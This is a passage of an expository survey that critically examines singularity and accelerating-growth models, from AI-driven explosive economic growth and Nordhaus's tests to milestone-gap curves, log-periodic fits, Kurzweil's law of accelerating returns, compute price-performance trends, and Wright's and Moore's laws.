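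Their condition closely resembles the one for the old population loop. Growth was hyperbolic when m was greater than bs, where m measures how progress depends on the number of researchers, b measures how much harder ideas become to find, and s is land's share of output. With machines as the researchers, s becomes the output share of all inputs that investment cannot multiply. If machines do all the research but people still do the rest of the work, s includes labour's share, about 0.6. With m at 1, b must then be below about 1.7. Kremer's estimate of b, 0.6, meets this condition, but the estimate of around 3 from modern research data does not. If machines take over the rest of the work as well, s might fall to a tenth, and either value of b would allow a singularity. In a version of this calculation where Roodman gives natural resources a tenth of output, growth remains explosive until ideas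 get harder to find about three times as steeply as modern US data suggest.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give three reasons to expect explosive growth, about ten times as fast as today's: this restored feedback would speed up growth, a workforce of machines could expand very quickly, and automating many tasks within a few years would raise output sharply even if growth later settled down. They also weigh nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow adoption, and think most are unlikely to be decisive alone. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should yet be highly confident of it.

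### Nordhaus's tests

If such a change were coming gradually, economic statistics should show early signs of it. The economist William Nordhaus looked for them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015. His central question is how easily information technology can replace other products and workers. If consumers readily switch to information products as they get cheaper, those products will take up a growing share of spending and raise overall growth. If firms readily replace workers with information capital, such as computers and software, capital's share of income should rise towards 100%, and growth in productivity, capital and wages should speed up.

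Most of the signs Nordhaus looked for were absent. Productivity growth was not accelerating, and capital was not growing faster and faster relative to output. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of total capital had both risen, but so slowly that any singularity would still be many decades away. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, notes that the tests do not distinguish output that becomes infinite at a finite date from growth that merely keeps speeding up. Nordhaus was looking for a marked acceleration of either kind.

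Later US growth figures show no break either. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that real growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic recession. These results are good evidence that automation had not yet changed the economy's overall growth. They are weaker evidence about whether a sudden change is near, because in Hanson's model a new era adds almost nothing to the growth rate until a year or so before it becomes obvious. The same tests could therefore come back negative shortly before a transition.

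### Tasks that resist automation

Aghion, Jones and Jones also explain why extensive automation might leave the growth rate roughly unchanged. A surplus of one task in production often cannot make up for a shortage of another. As machines make some tasks cheap, those tasks shrink as a share of the economy, and spending shifts to the tasks that still need people. This effect, called Baumol's cost disease, is why farming now employs few people in rich countries after becoming far more productive, while teaching and care employ many.

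Suppose a product takes ten one-hour tasks to make, always in the same proportions. If machines do nine of them instantly and for free, all the workers can move to the tenth, and output rises tenfold. After that, output grows only as fast as people get better at the tenth task, however much the machines improve.

How far automation can raise output before it reaches this limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The elasticity is zero when tasks must be combined in fixed proportions. If it were one half, automating the same nine tasks would raise output a hundredfold. If it were 1 or more, the remaining task would set no limit.

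Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate the size of the effect in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They find that automation has raised US productivity mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. When they project this forward with an elasticity below 1, growth accelerates very gradually over the next 75 years. Output is only about 4% higher in 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and about 19% higher in 2060.

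The bottleneck argument puts a firmer limit on how far automation can raise output than on how fast. In the example with fixed proportions, a tenfold rise over eight years would mean growth of about 33% a year, which is explosive by Davidson's definition even though the growth is temporary. Jones and Tonetti find that growth accelerates slowly, partly because they calibrate their model to past automation, which took generations. If AI systems learned most of the remaining tasks within a decade, bottlenecks would still cap output, but only after a very large rise.

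The cap also disappears if machines can eventually do every task that growth depends on. Pascual Restrepo explores this case in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), separating essential "bottleneck" work from supplementary work that the economy can grow without. As computing power becomes abundant, machines take over all of the bottleneck work, people may keep some of the rest, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Output then grows in line with computing power, so growth is limited by how quickly the economy can add chip factories and power plants.

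## Shrinking gaps between turning points in history

People can at least estimate population and output, but another group of models uses only dates. Researchers list the great turning points of history, measure the gaps between them, and find that the gaps keep getting shorter. If the gaps shrink fast enough, infinitely many turning points fit into a finite time and the dates converge on a limit.

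### Henry Adams's phases

The American historian Henry Adams calculated such a limit in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated January 1909 and first published in 1919, after his death, in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He compared changes in human thought to ice turning into water and then steam, and divided history into religious, mechanical, electric and "ethereal" phases. (Physicists of the time thought that an invisible ether carried light.) The mechanical phase ran from about 1600, the age of Galileo and Descartes, to 1900. Adams supposed that the length of each phase, in years, is the square root of the length of the previous one.

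A mechanical phase of 300 years then implies a religious phase of 90,000 years, an electric phase of about 17.5 years and an ethereal phase of about 4 years. Thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted a hundred years longer, the limit would come around 2025. Adams did not know what would follow, and suggested either a long stationary period or human control of "cosmic forces".

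Adams took only one of the four lengths from history and calculated the other three from it. His results also depend on the unit of time. In months, the mechanical phase lasts 3,600, whose square root is 60, so the electric phase would last five years instead of seventeen. Repeated square roots approach 1, so further phases would settle at about a year each and never converge on an end date. Adams got an end date only by making the fourth phase the last. He presented the calculation as an imaginary case and left the real formula to physicists.

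### Why the dates converge

Later authors mostly replaced the square root with a fixed ratio, which works in any unit. Suppose that a turning point occurs in year 0, the next comes 1,000 years later, and each gap after that is half as long as the one before. The dates are 0, 1000, 1500, 1750, 1875 and so on, and they converge on the year 2000. In general, if the first gap is L and each later gap is the previous one divided by g, the gaps add up to

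L + L/g + L/g² + ... = L g/(g - 1)

This sum is finite whenever g is above 1. With L at 1,000 and g at 2, it is 2,000 years.

The rate of events is 1 divided by the gap between them. In year 1000 the next gap is 500 years, so the rate is 1/500 per year, with 1,000 years left before the singularity date, t_c, which is 2000. In year 1500 the rate is 1/250, with 500 years left. At every turning point, the rate equals 2 divided by the time left, which is a hyperbola with its singularity at t_c. If each gap is g times as long as the next, the 2 becomes g/(g - 1). The number of events rises far more slowly than the rate, since each halving of the time left adds only one event.

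### Kurzweil's chart and two lists of milestones

The best-known chart of these shrinking gaps is "Countdown to Singularity", from Kurzweil's 2005 book. It plots the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone occurred. On logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line from the early universe to the present.

One version of the chart uses milestones that the physicist Theodore Modis published in 2002 and 2003. Kurzweil left out the Big Bang, so his version has 27, from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Modis himself expects the pace of milestones to level off and fall. In 2003 the Russian physicist Alexander Panov presented a similar list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Some writers call the accelerating curve the "Snooks-Panov vertical",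 after Panov and the economic historian Graeme Snooks, who described a similar acceleration in the 1990s.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, analysed both lists in the same way. Following Panov, he divided 1 by each gap to get a rate of events per year. He then looked for the singularity date that let a power of the time left fit the rates best. For the milestones of Modis and Kurzweil he found

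rate = 2.054/(2029 - t)^1.003

and for Panov's list

rate = 1.886/(2027 - t)^1.01

Both powers are almost exactly 1, and R-squared is 0.999 in both cases. A constant of about 2 means each gap is roughly half the one before, by the formula g/(g - 1). The table compares the latest gaps in Modis's list, which counts 2000 as the present, with the gaps on Korotayev's curve.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Years on the curve |
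|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 11,000 | 6,093 | 5,370 |
| The wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 2,403 |
| Greek democracy, the Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 1,201 |
| Zero and decimals, the fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 715 |
| Printing, the discovery of the New World | 539 | 314 | 277 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |
| Modern physics, radio, cars | 100 | 50 | 63 |
| Structure of DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 38 |

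Korotayev points out that Kurzweil called this pattern exponential although his own chart shows a hyperbola. If the rate grew exponentially, each tenfold rise would take the same number of years. In these lists, one tenfold rise took 1.8 billion years, from 2 billion to 200 million years ago, while a later one took only 1,800 years, from 2,000 to 200 years ago. Kurzweil printed a graph of 1/x a few pages after the chart, apparently without noticing that his milestones followed the same curve.

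Korotayev reads t_c as a sign that acceleration is giving way to a slowdown, as it did for population, and does not expect the rate to become infinite. He thinks the slowdown began decades before 2027.

Extending the curve past 1995, the date of Modis's last milestone, gives further milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Each should be as important as the transistor or the Internet. It is hard to say whether this forecast has failed, because neither list has a rule for excluding weak milestones, so a supporter could easily name four candidates.

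### Why any list might thin out with age

People know more about recent events and divide them more finely. Modis groups the Cambrian explosion and the first vertebrates, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles into a single milestone, but gives the twentieth century three. Panov counts both the rise of the mammals and the end of the Communist bloc as transitions. If someone compiling a list picks about as many events from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before that, and as many again from the preceding nine thousand, the gaps between events will shrink towards the present whatever happened in history.

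A made-up list with equal numbers of events per power of ten closely imitates the real ones. Suppose events occurred 10,000, 5,000, 2,000, 1,000, 500, 200, 100, 50 and 20 years before 2000, three for each power of ten. The rate of events multiplied by the years left before 2000 is then always between 1.7 and 2. On logarithmic axes, the points lie near a straight line, with an R-squared above 0.99. Modis's list has about three milestones per power of ten and Panov's a little over two, so this habit of selection would produce constants near 2.

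It would also put the singularity date close to when the compiler was writing. Modis and Panov made their lists shortly after 2000, and Korotayev's fits to those lists give dates of 2029 and 2027. The gap of about 25 years between the lists and these dates is negligible on a scale of billions of years. Adams, writing in 1909, arrived at a date of 1921.

Korotayev says he had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov chose, described and dated their events. He changed his mind because their lists were independent yet produced nearly the same curve. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, neither knew of the other, and their original reference lists share no source. Eighteen of Panov's 30 references are Russian works, while Modis used only Western ones. The lists agree closely on the name and date of just one event, the origin of life. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has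 ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match.

This rules out copying but not a bias that both men shared. Both lived at the end of the twentieth century and knew more about its history than about the Jurassic. The small overlap also weakens Korotayev's case. If two lists of mostly different turning points give the same curve, the curve cannot depend much on which events really were turning points. A real acceleration could produce that result, but so could a shared habit of choosing events spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale.

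A fair null model would build in that habit by generating many artificial lists in which events become rarer in proportion to their age. Each list would be fitted as Korotayev fitted his, including the search for the best t_c, to see how often the fit is as good as his. The real lists would have to fit better than the artificial ones. A more direct test would compare lists compiled in different centuries. The date of a real singularity should be the same in all of them, but a date that comes from the compilers' memory should be later in later lists. Judges could also rate events without seeing their dates, using a fixed standard such as the number of new kinds of organism or the energy used per person.

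### Combinations and wide error bounds

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, suggest a mechanism for the pattern. In their model, new things arise from combinations of existing ones, and larger combinations are less likely to succeed. Each new element can join any of the old combinations, so it multiplies the rate of further novelty by a fixed factor. That factor is the fixed ratio by which the gaps shrink, and it makes the rate of events hyperbolic. They concede that they know of no specific mechanism behind these milestones. They also estimate the factor from the dates the model is supposed to explain, so the model shows how such a pattern could arise but adds no evidence that it did.

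They also object to Korotayev's comparison with von Foerster's population curve. In the population equation, the number of people grows towards infinity in inverse proportion to the time left, whereas with milestones only the rate at which they occur grows this way, and their total number rises slowly. In their framework, the population pattern comes from interactions between pairs and the milestone pattern from combinations of every size, so the similar formulas are not evidence of a single process.

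Bellina and colleagues' own fits put the singularity at about 2058, plus or minus 18 years, for Modis's list and about 2016, plus or minus 3, for Panov's. Panov had calculated 2004 from his list, which has also produced a date of 2027. They conclude that a reliable estimate is "almost impossible", because the errors are large and the result depends heavily on where the data end.

Their first date also contains an error. They count Modis's ages back from 2020, although Modis counted from 2000, so they place the structure of DNA and the transistor in 1970. Moving the series back by 20 years gives a singularity in about 2038. The date is also very sensitive to the last gap, since each year added to it delays the predicted singularity by about two years in their method. Modis dates the Internet and the human genome to 1995. If he had used 2003, when the Human Genome Project finished, the predicted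 singularity would be about 16 years later.

A date with a small error range can also be unreliable. Bellina and colleagues get 2084 for world population, with an error of less than a year because that series is shorter and has more points. But this date is 57 years later than von Foerster's, and population growth has been slowing since the 1960s.

They add that the singularity disappears if the model advances in separate steps of time, because a finite number of steps cannot reach infinity. To illustrate this, they forecast the next two milestones for about 2045 and 2065, the second after their singularity date. But each step in that forecast runs from one milestone to the next, and each gap is about two-thirds of the one before. By the sum above, the milestones would still converge, in about 2103, so this version postpones the limit without removing it.

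### Growth with quickening oscillations

Dates whose gaps shrink by a fixed ratio are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of the time left. The same idea can apply to a measured quantity that rises in waves. Log-periodic growth is growth towards a singularity date with oscillations that get shorter by a constant factor as the date approaches:

x = A + (t_c - t)^z [B + C cos(ω log(t_c - t) + φ)]

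Without the cosine, this formula is a constant A plus a power of the time left until t_c, and it becomes infinite at t_c if z is negative. C sets the size of the oscillations, φ their starting point and ω their spacing. Each full oscillation is shorter than the last by a factor of e^(2π/ω). When ω is 6.3, the factor is about 2.7, so an oscillation of 270 years is followed by one of about 100 years and then one of about 37.

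Johansen and Sornette gave two reasons for adding the oscillations. First, materials under stress often crack in bursts separated by quiet periods, and the bursts come faster as the final break approaches. They thought cycles in population and economic life might arise similarly. Second, the oscillations improved the fit. For world population from year 0 to 1998, a power law in the time left before the singularity put it in 2078. The best fit with oscillations had ω at 6.3 and a singularity in 2056, and its typical error was about a quarter as large. A second solution put the singularity in 2079.

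Their preferred fit to 210 years of the Dow Jones stock index, with t_c at 2053, had a similar ω of 6.5. This fit used a more elaborate formula that lets the spacing of the oscillations drift. World output provides less evidence for the date than their summary suggests, because they tried fixed dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060 instead of estimating one from the output series, and found all three satisfactory. For both output and stock prices, they also fitted the curve to the logarithm of the quantity, which implies far faster growth than an ordinary hyperbola.

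They nevertheless took their range for population, 2052 plus or minus 10 years, to hold for the economy as well.

### Finding waves in short series

Oscillations are easy to find in series like these. Totals such as population carry the effects of past shocks forward, so they stay above or below a smooth trend for long stretches. A cosine whose size, spacing and starting point can be adjusted can follow a few such swings even if they have no common cause. With t_c at 2056 and ω at 6.3, the population data from year 0 to 1998 cover fewer than four oscillations. The first four data points are for the years 0, 1000, 1250 and 1500, so they give very little information about the first oscillation.

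The formula has seven free parameters, three more than the version without waves, so its error should be smaller, although a fall to a quarter is more than a slight improvement. Johansen and Sornette also removed the trend and searched the remainder for a regular rhythm in logarithmic time. They found such a rhythm in seven of eight versions of the population series. But they removed the trend using parameters from the log-periodic fit itself. The eight versions also differ by only a few points at either end, so the tests were not independent.

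To show that the waves are real, researchers would need to fit the whole formula to artificial series with the same trend and long-lasting shocks but no rhythm. The wave in the real data should stand out from the waves fitted to those series.

### Evolutionary trees

Sornette's work on such patterns led the astrophysicist Laurent Nottale to look for them in the tree of life, according to *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009). In *L'arbre de la vie a-t-il une structure fractale ?* (1999), Chaline, Nottale and Grou imagine an evolutionary tree in which each branch divides into the same number of smaller ones, and a branch's length represents the time between two major evolutionary leaps. If every branch is shorter than its parent by the same ratio g, the lengths of successive branches add up to a finite total, and the leaps converge on a critical date. Chaline and his colleagues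 interpret that date as the end of the lineage's capacity to evolve, which need not mean extinction.

| Lineage | Leaps fitted | Critical date |
|---|---|---|
| From the origin of life to the first primates | 8 | 15 million years ago, with a range from 35 million years ago to 25 million years ahead |
| Sauropod dinosaurs | 5 | 139 million years ago |
| North American horses | 9 | About now, plus or minus 4 million years |
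| Primates, including humans | 7 | 2.3 million years from now |
| Rodents | 7 or 8 | 12 or 35 million years from now |

Chaline and colleagues considered the problem of memory, which they called a "perspective" bias. Older fossils are rarer and harder to date, which could spread the known events evenly on a logarithmic scale. They reasoned that such a bias would put every critical date at the present. The dates for two of their five lineages do match the present within the margin of error, but those for primates and rodents fall in the future, and the date for sauropods falls in the distant past. By the same test, the lists of Modis and Panov look like products of this bias.

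The sauropods are the best evidence in this group, because all five dates are more than 150 million years old and converge on a time long before any human observer. But five dates give only four gaps, of 30, 20, 15 and 8 million years, and four unequal gaps in random order would shrink steadily one time in 24. A slightly different geological timescale moves the critical date from 139 to 122 million years ago. When Chaline and colleagues used the dates of all dinosaur families, they found no acceleration. They explained that the full list mixes major and minor branches. That may be true, but it makes the result depend on choosing the right branches.

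Other fits needed similar choices. For rodents, two ways of reading the same peaks in the fossil record gave the two critical dates in the table. For horses, they treated the first three genera as a single event and assumed that three more were missing between 6 and 2 million years ago. To judge significance, they compared their fits with sorted random dates. This comparison accounts for the sorting but not the freedom to choose which events to include.

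The law also covers gaps that grow over time. *Fractal structure of evolutionary trees* (2002) shows that the group had fitted the law to seven lineages. Six sped up towards a critical date, while echinoderms (starfish and their relatives) slowed down after one. Others have applied the law to music. *Is the evolution of jazz described by a log periodic law?* finds that new styles came faster until the mid-1950s and then more slowly. Since g can be above, below or equal to 1, the gaps may shrink, grow or stay the same. Only an irregular sequence would count against the law, and a researcher can often smooth one by merging or splitting events.

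### How the forecasts turned out

*Scale relativity and fractal space-time* (Nottale, 2008) describes a fit to 14 economic crises in Western civilisation since the Neolithic. In the fit, each gap is shorter than the last by a factor of 1.32, and the critical date is 2080, plus or minus 30 years. Johansen and Sornette found the agreement with their own date of 2052 striking. But the list has one crisis for the whole of ancient Rome and four for Britain between 1775 and 1935, which strongly suggests that it divides recent history more finely. The last four gaps, of 55, 50, 55 and 40 years, barely shrink, although a factor of 1.32 would have cut them from 55 years to about 24.

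The 1996 fit predicted a crisis between 1997 and 2000, and Nottale counted the market crashes of 1998 and 2000 as successes. The next crises were due in 2015 to 2020 and 2030 to 2035. The pandemic recession of 2020 falls just inside the first of these periods, though no one could have predicted a virus from an economic chronology. The financial crisis of 2008, the worst since the 1930s, falls midway between two of the predicted periods.

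Johansen and Sornette's fit implied that the Dow Jones would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they warned that the extrapolation should be taken with a "hand-full of salt". The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it began 2026 at about 48,000. The first forecast was only a few years early. The second required growth of more than 16% a year after 2020, whereas the index grew by an average of about 6% a year from 2000 to the start of 2026.

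Nottale's paper also includes a much shorter-term forecast, for Arctic sea ice. He fitted the ice data with a related curve, without oscillations, that falls ever faster towards a critical date. The curve matched the low ice levels of 2007 and 2008 far better than a steady decline did. It implied that the ice would disappear by September 2011, but about 4.3 million square kilometres remained that month.

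## Whether single technologies improve faster and faster

Choosing which events count as turning points takes judgement, but engineers can measure how much a machine does for a given price. Computing has a long record of very fast improvement, so people who expect technology to keep speeding up usually start there.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better tools for the next, so its speed and cost-effectiveness grow exponentially. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so "the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially", which makes the growth double exponential. He applies the law to biological evolution and to all technology, and his "Countdown to Singularity" chart illustrates it.

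Kurzweil's main evidence is the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. This speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

Kurzweil accepts that any single approach to building computers, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. He counts five so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. When one nears its limit, another replaces it. He expected the shrinking of transistors to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to come next. This explains how growth can continue after one paradigm levels off, but not why the next should arrive on time or improve faster than the last.

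A small model is supposed to supply the reason. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Knowledge grows in proportion to the amount of computing people do, which is V multiplied by their spending, N. So

dW/dt = c N W

where c is a constant. If spending is constant, W and V grow exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate of W rises with it, and V follows a double exponential. (The solution Kurzweil prints is slower, with a logarithm that grows as the square of time, but the equation itself does lead to a double exponential.)

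In the model, V stays finite because it is proportional to knowledge. Kurzweil calls this assumption conservative, since innovations usually multiply each other's effects. If each new piece of knowledge multiplied V by a fixed factor, dV/dt would be proportional to V², even with constant spending. V would then grow hyperbolically, with a growth exponent of 2, and reach a singularity in finite time.

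For the twentieth-century data he gives the formula

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year - 1900)/100) - 11)

In the formula, the growth rate rises by about 1.2% a year, so the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000. The model makes the growth rate proportional to spending, so spending on computing would have had to grow by only 1.2% a year for a century. That is hard to believe of an industry that barely existed in 1900. The model therefore does not explain the data, although the formula may describe them well.

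### Six long records of information technology

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested the acceleration more carefully in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They used six series that Koh and Magee had compiled, covering data storage, transmission and calculation, each measured with and without cost. Five of the series begin in the nineteenth century. The analysis counts only record-breaking devices, so missing data on ordinary devices do not affect the result.

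They fitted the equation dx/dt = k x^p to each series, allowing for correlation between neighbouring errors. The exponent p was statistically significantly above 1 in all six, so they could reject a single exponential (p = 1) for each.

They could not tell which faster-than-exponential curve was right. Besides the hyperbola, they tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of exponentials joined at a break. They scored the fits with a criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily than the Akaike criterion does. The pair of exponentials fit better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential fit worse than the hyperbola in four, but the differences were too small to rank the curves. The singularity dates were also far too uncertain to use.

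This supports Kurzweil's claim that computing progress sped up, but not his claim that the acceleration follows a law. A single jump from one steady rate to a faster one fits the data about as well, and William Nordhaus had already found a major break in the growth of computer speed around the Second World War. If there was only one jump, the data give no reason to expect another.

Nagy and colleagues also suggest a mechanism for the hyperbola. An innovation has many requirements, and it arrives when inventors meet the last of them. If the dates when they meet each requirement are treated as random, standard results about the largest of many random numbers lead to exponential, slower or hyperbolic growth. Growth is hyperbolic when there is a latest possible date for meeting every requirement, and that date becomes the singularity. The mechanism includes no reason for such a deadline to exist.

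They warn that all these fits describe past data and may not predict later performance. Koh and Magee published their database in 2006, so the series also lack data from the last two decades.

### Computation per dollar since 2001

Kurzweil's formula gives about 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023, which is close to his estimate of the capacity of a human brain. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) points out that the figure in Kurzweil's own later data was about 100 times lower than this.

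The research organisation Epoch AI has newer figures, which divide the peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. By the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. This unit multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so switching to less precise numbers does not by itself raise the figure. In 16-bit operations, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10^13 per second, while Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1 × 10^17, over 1,200 times as much.

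Counting 8-bit operations and adjusting for inflation since 2001 reduces the gap to a factor of about 340. With or without these adjustments, the hardware of late 2025 matched the formula's level for 2016 to 2018. AI chips are a fair comparison because Kurzweil made his projections for neural-network calculations, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones.

The gap is also widening. The formula's doubling time is now about 0.9 years, but actual doubling times have lengthened since the turn of the century:

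| Period | What a dollar buys | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 to 1950 | Kurzweil's calculators and computers | 3 years |
| 1950 to 1966 | The same | 2 years |
| 1997 to 2003 | Cheapest computing hardware on record | 0.9 years |
| 2003 to 2012 | The same | 1.4 years |
| 2012 to 2023 | The same | 1.7 years |
| 2016 to 2025 | Nvidia's P100 chip against its GB300 | 1.7 years |
| 2023 to 2025 | Average AI chip sold | 1.7 years |

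The third, fourth and fifth rows come from a former chip designer's comment on the forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023). The commenter noted that successive hundredfold improvements took 6, 9 and 11 years. The last two rows use Epoch AI's figures. The measures differ, so the match between the last three rows is partly luck, but none of them shows acceleration in the past decade. Hardware price-performance is improving quickly and steadily, but more slowly than it was around 2000.

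A shorter record could easily mislead. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Growth since 2023 has averaged 49% a year, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Someone who looked only at the last 18 months would think that price-performance was following Kurzweil's curve again.

The 2023 forum post argued for trusting the longer trend because short records capture only one paradigm. It claimed that a new paradigm could make computing about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with 10 times on an ordinary exponential. The point about short records is reasonable, but the post's doubling time of 0.93 years implies only about a 180-fold improvement in seven years, or about 230-fold if the doubling time keeps shrinking as it does in Kurzweil's formula. A doubling time of 0.93 years would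 also have given about an eightfold gain from early 2023 to late 2025, but Epoch AI's average rose 2.5-fold, almost exactly what the ordinary exponential implied.

The two kinds of growth give very different forecasts for 2045. At 49% growth a year, $1,000 would buy about 2 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second by then. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that in 2005 Kurzweil projected 10^26 for the mid-2040s.

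These figures cover only the purchase price of hardware and its peak speed. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit calculations. AI developers usually train models with less precise, faster calculations, so the dataset understates the performance per dollar they get. Software adds further gains. In *The Price of Progress*, Thompson (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on AI benchmarks falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because of better algorithms and competition.

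### Steady trends with random shocks

Most technologies improve far more slowly than computers, and some hardly improve at all. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, note that coal costs about the same as it did in 1890, adjusted for inflation, and that nuclear electricity has become more expensive. But the price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Kurzweil's claim that his law covers all technology is therefore wrong if it means everything gets cheaper at an accelerating rate.

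Farmer and Lafond took 66 technologies and kept the 53 that were clearly improving. They assumed that the logarithm of cost falls by a constant amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so a bad year raises the starting point for every later year. The expected squared error of a forecast is then

K² (h + h²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, h is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks piling up. The second comes from getting the trend slightly wrong, which matters more the further ahead one looks. The table gives the typical error in multiples of K.

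| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 33 yearly changes | Trend known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 |

A backtest of the model used 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on the five latest yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next year removed this discrepancy. For solar panels, the method gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at least as high as in 2013.

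If technologies generally sped up, forecasts from recent trends would underestimate later progress. Farmer and Lafond instead found that progress at long horizons was slightly slower than forecast, although the bias was not significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

This does not contradict the century-long acceleration in computing, because most of Farmer and Lafond's series have only 10 to 40 yearly figures. In Kurzweil's formula, the growth rate rises by about 20% from one 15-year period to the next. The logarithm of transistor prices fell by about 0.5 a year, with yearly shocks of 0.24. With shocks that large, a comparison of two 15-year averages has a standard error of about 17% of the rate, so it could easily miss a 20% rise. Farmer and Lafond accept that steady exponential improvement may hold only over 50 years or less.

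### Time or experience

The model of Farmer and Lafond generalises Moore's law, which originally described the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form, cost depends only on time:

C = B e^(-at)

Here B is the starting cost and a is the rate of decline. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, makes cost depend on X, the total number of units ever produced:

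C = B X^(-w)

B is now the cost of the first unit. Every doubling of X multiplies cost by 2^(-w). If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts cost by 20%, a percentage called the learning rate. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecasts if production grows exponentially. Substituting X = e^(gt) into Wright's law gives a cost of B e^(-wgt), which is Moore's law with a = wg. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, checked this on 62 technologies. Production had grown roughly exponentially in nearly all of them, and the measured rates of cost decline closely matched wg.

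In their backtests, Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Errors again grew as forecasts reached further ahead. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reached a similar result for 51 products. They showed that Wright's law can forecast much better only if production growth varies a lot, which it usually doesn't. Their tests also used the actual later production figures for Wright's law, which a real forecaster would not have.

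### What happens when production speeds up

The two laws separate when production accelerates. Suppose that each doubling of total production cuts cost by 20%, and that successive doublings take 8, 4, 2 and 1 years:

| Year | Total production | Cost | Yearly fall in cost since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | |
| 8 | 2 | 80 | 2.8% |
| 12 | 4 | 64 | 5.4% |
| 14 | 8 | 51 | 10.6% |
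| 15 | 16 | 41 | 20% |

Cost falls faster than exponentially even though the learning rate never changes. If production had kept doubling every eight years, cost in year 15 would still be 66. In the extreme case, where total production grows in inverse proportion to the time left before t_c, cost is proportional to (t_c - t)^w and reaches zero at t_c. A technology can therefore improve faster and faster because people are making it at an accelerating rate, even if it isn't getting easier to improve.

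This works only if production causes costs to fall. Lower prices also raise production by attracting more buyers. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) studied American production in the Second World War, when military need largely set demand. They found that production experience and a separate improvement over time contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs. If that holds elsewhere, doubling the growth rate of production would make costs fall about 50% faster, whereas under Wright's law alone they would fall twice as fast.

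AI chips provide a rough recent test. According to Epoch AI, quarterly spending on them rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, and the computing power sold each quarter rose about fortyfold. Yet their price-performance improved no faster than its average since 2016. The surge may have had less effect than Wright's law implies, but Nvidia's high margins make prices an imperfect guide to costs. Chip manufacturers also learn from making other kinds of chips, and total chip production grew far less.

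Production cannot accelerate forever. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) describe many technologies whose use grows slowly, then rapidly, and then levels off. Once use levels off, each doubling of cumulative production takes longer, so under Wright's law costs fall more slowly.

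## Saturation, diminishing innovation and developmental accounts

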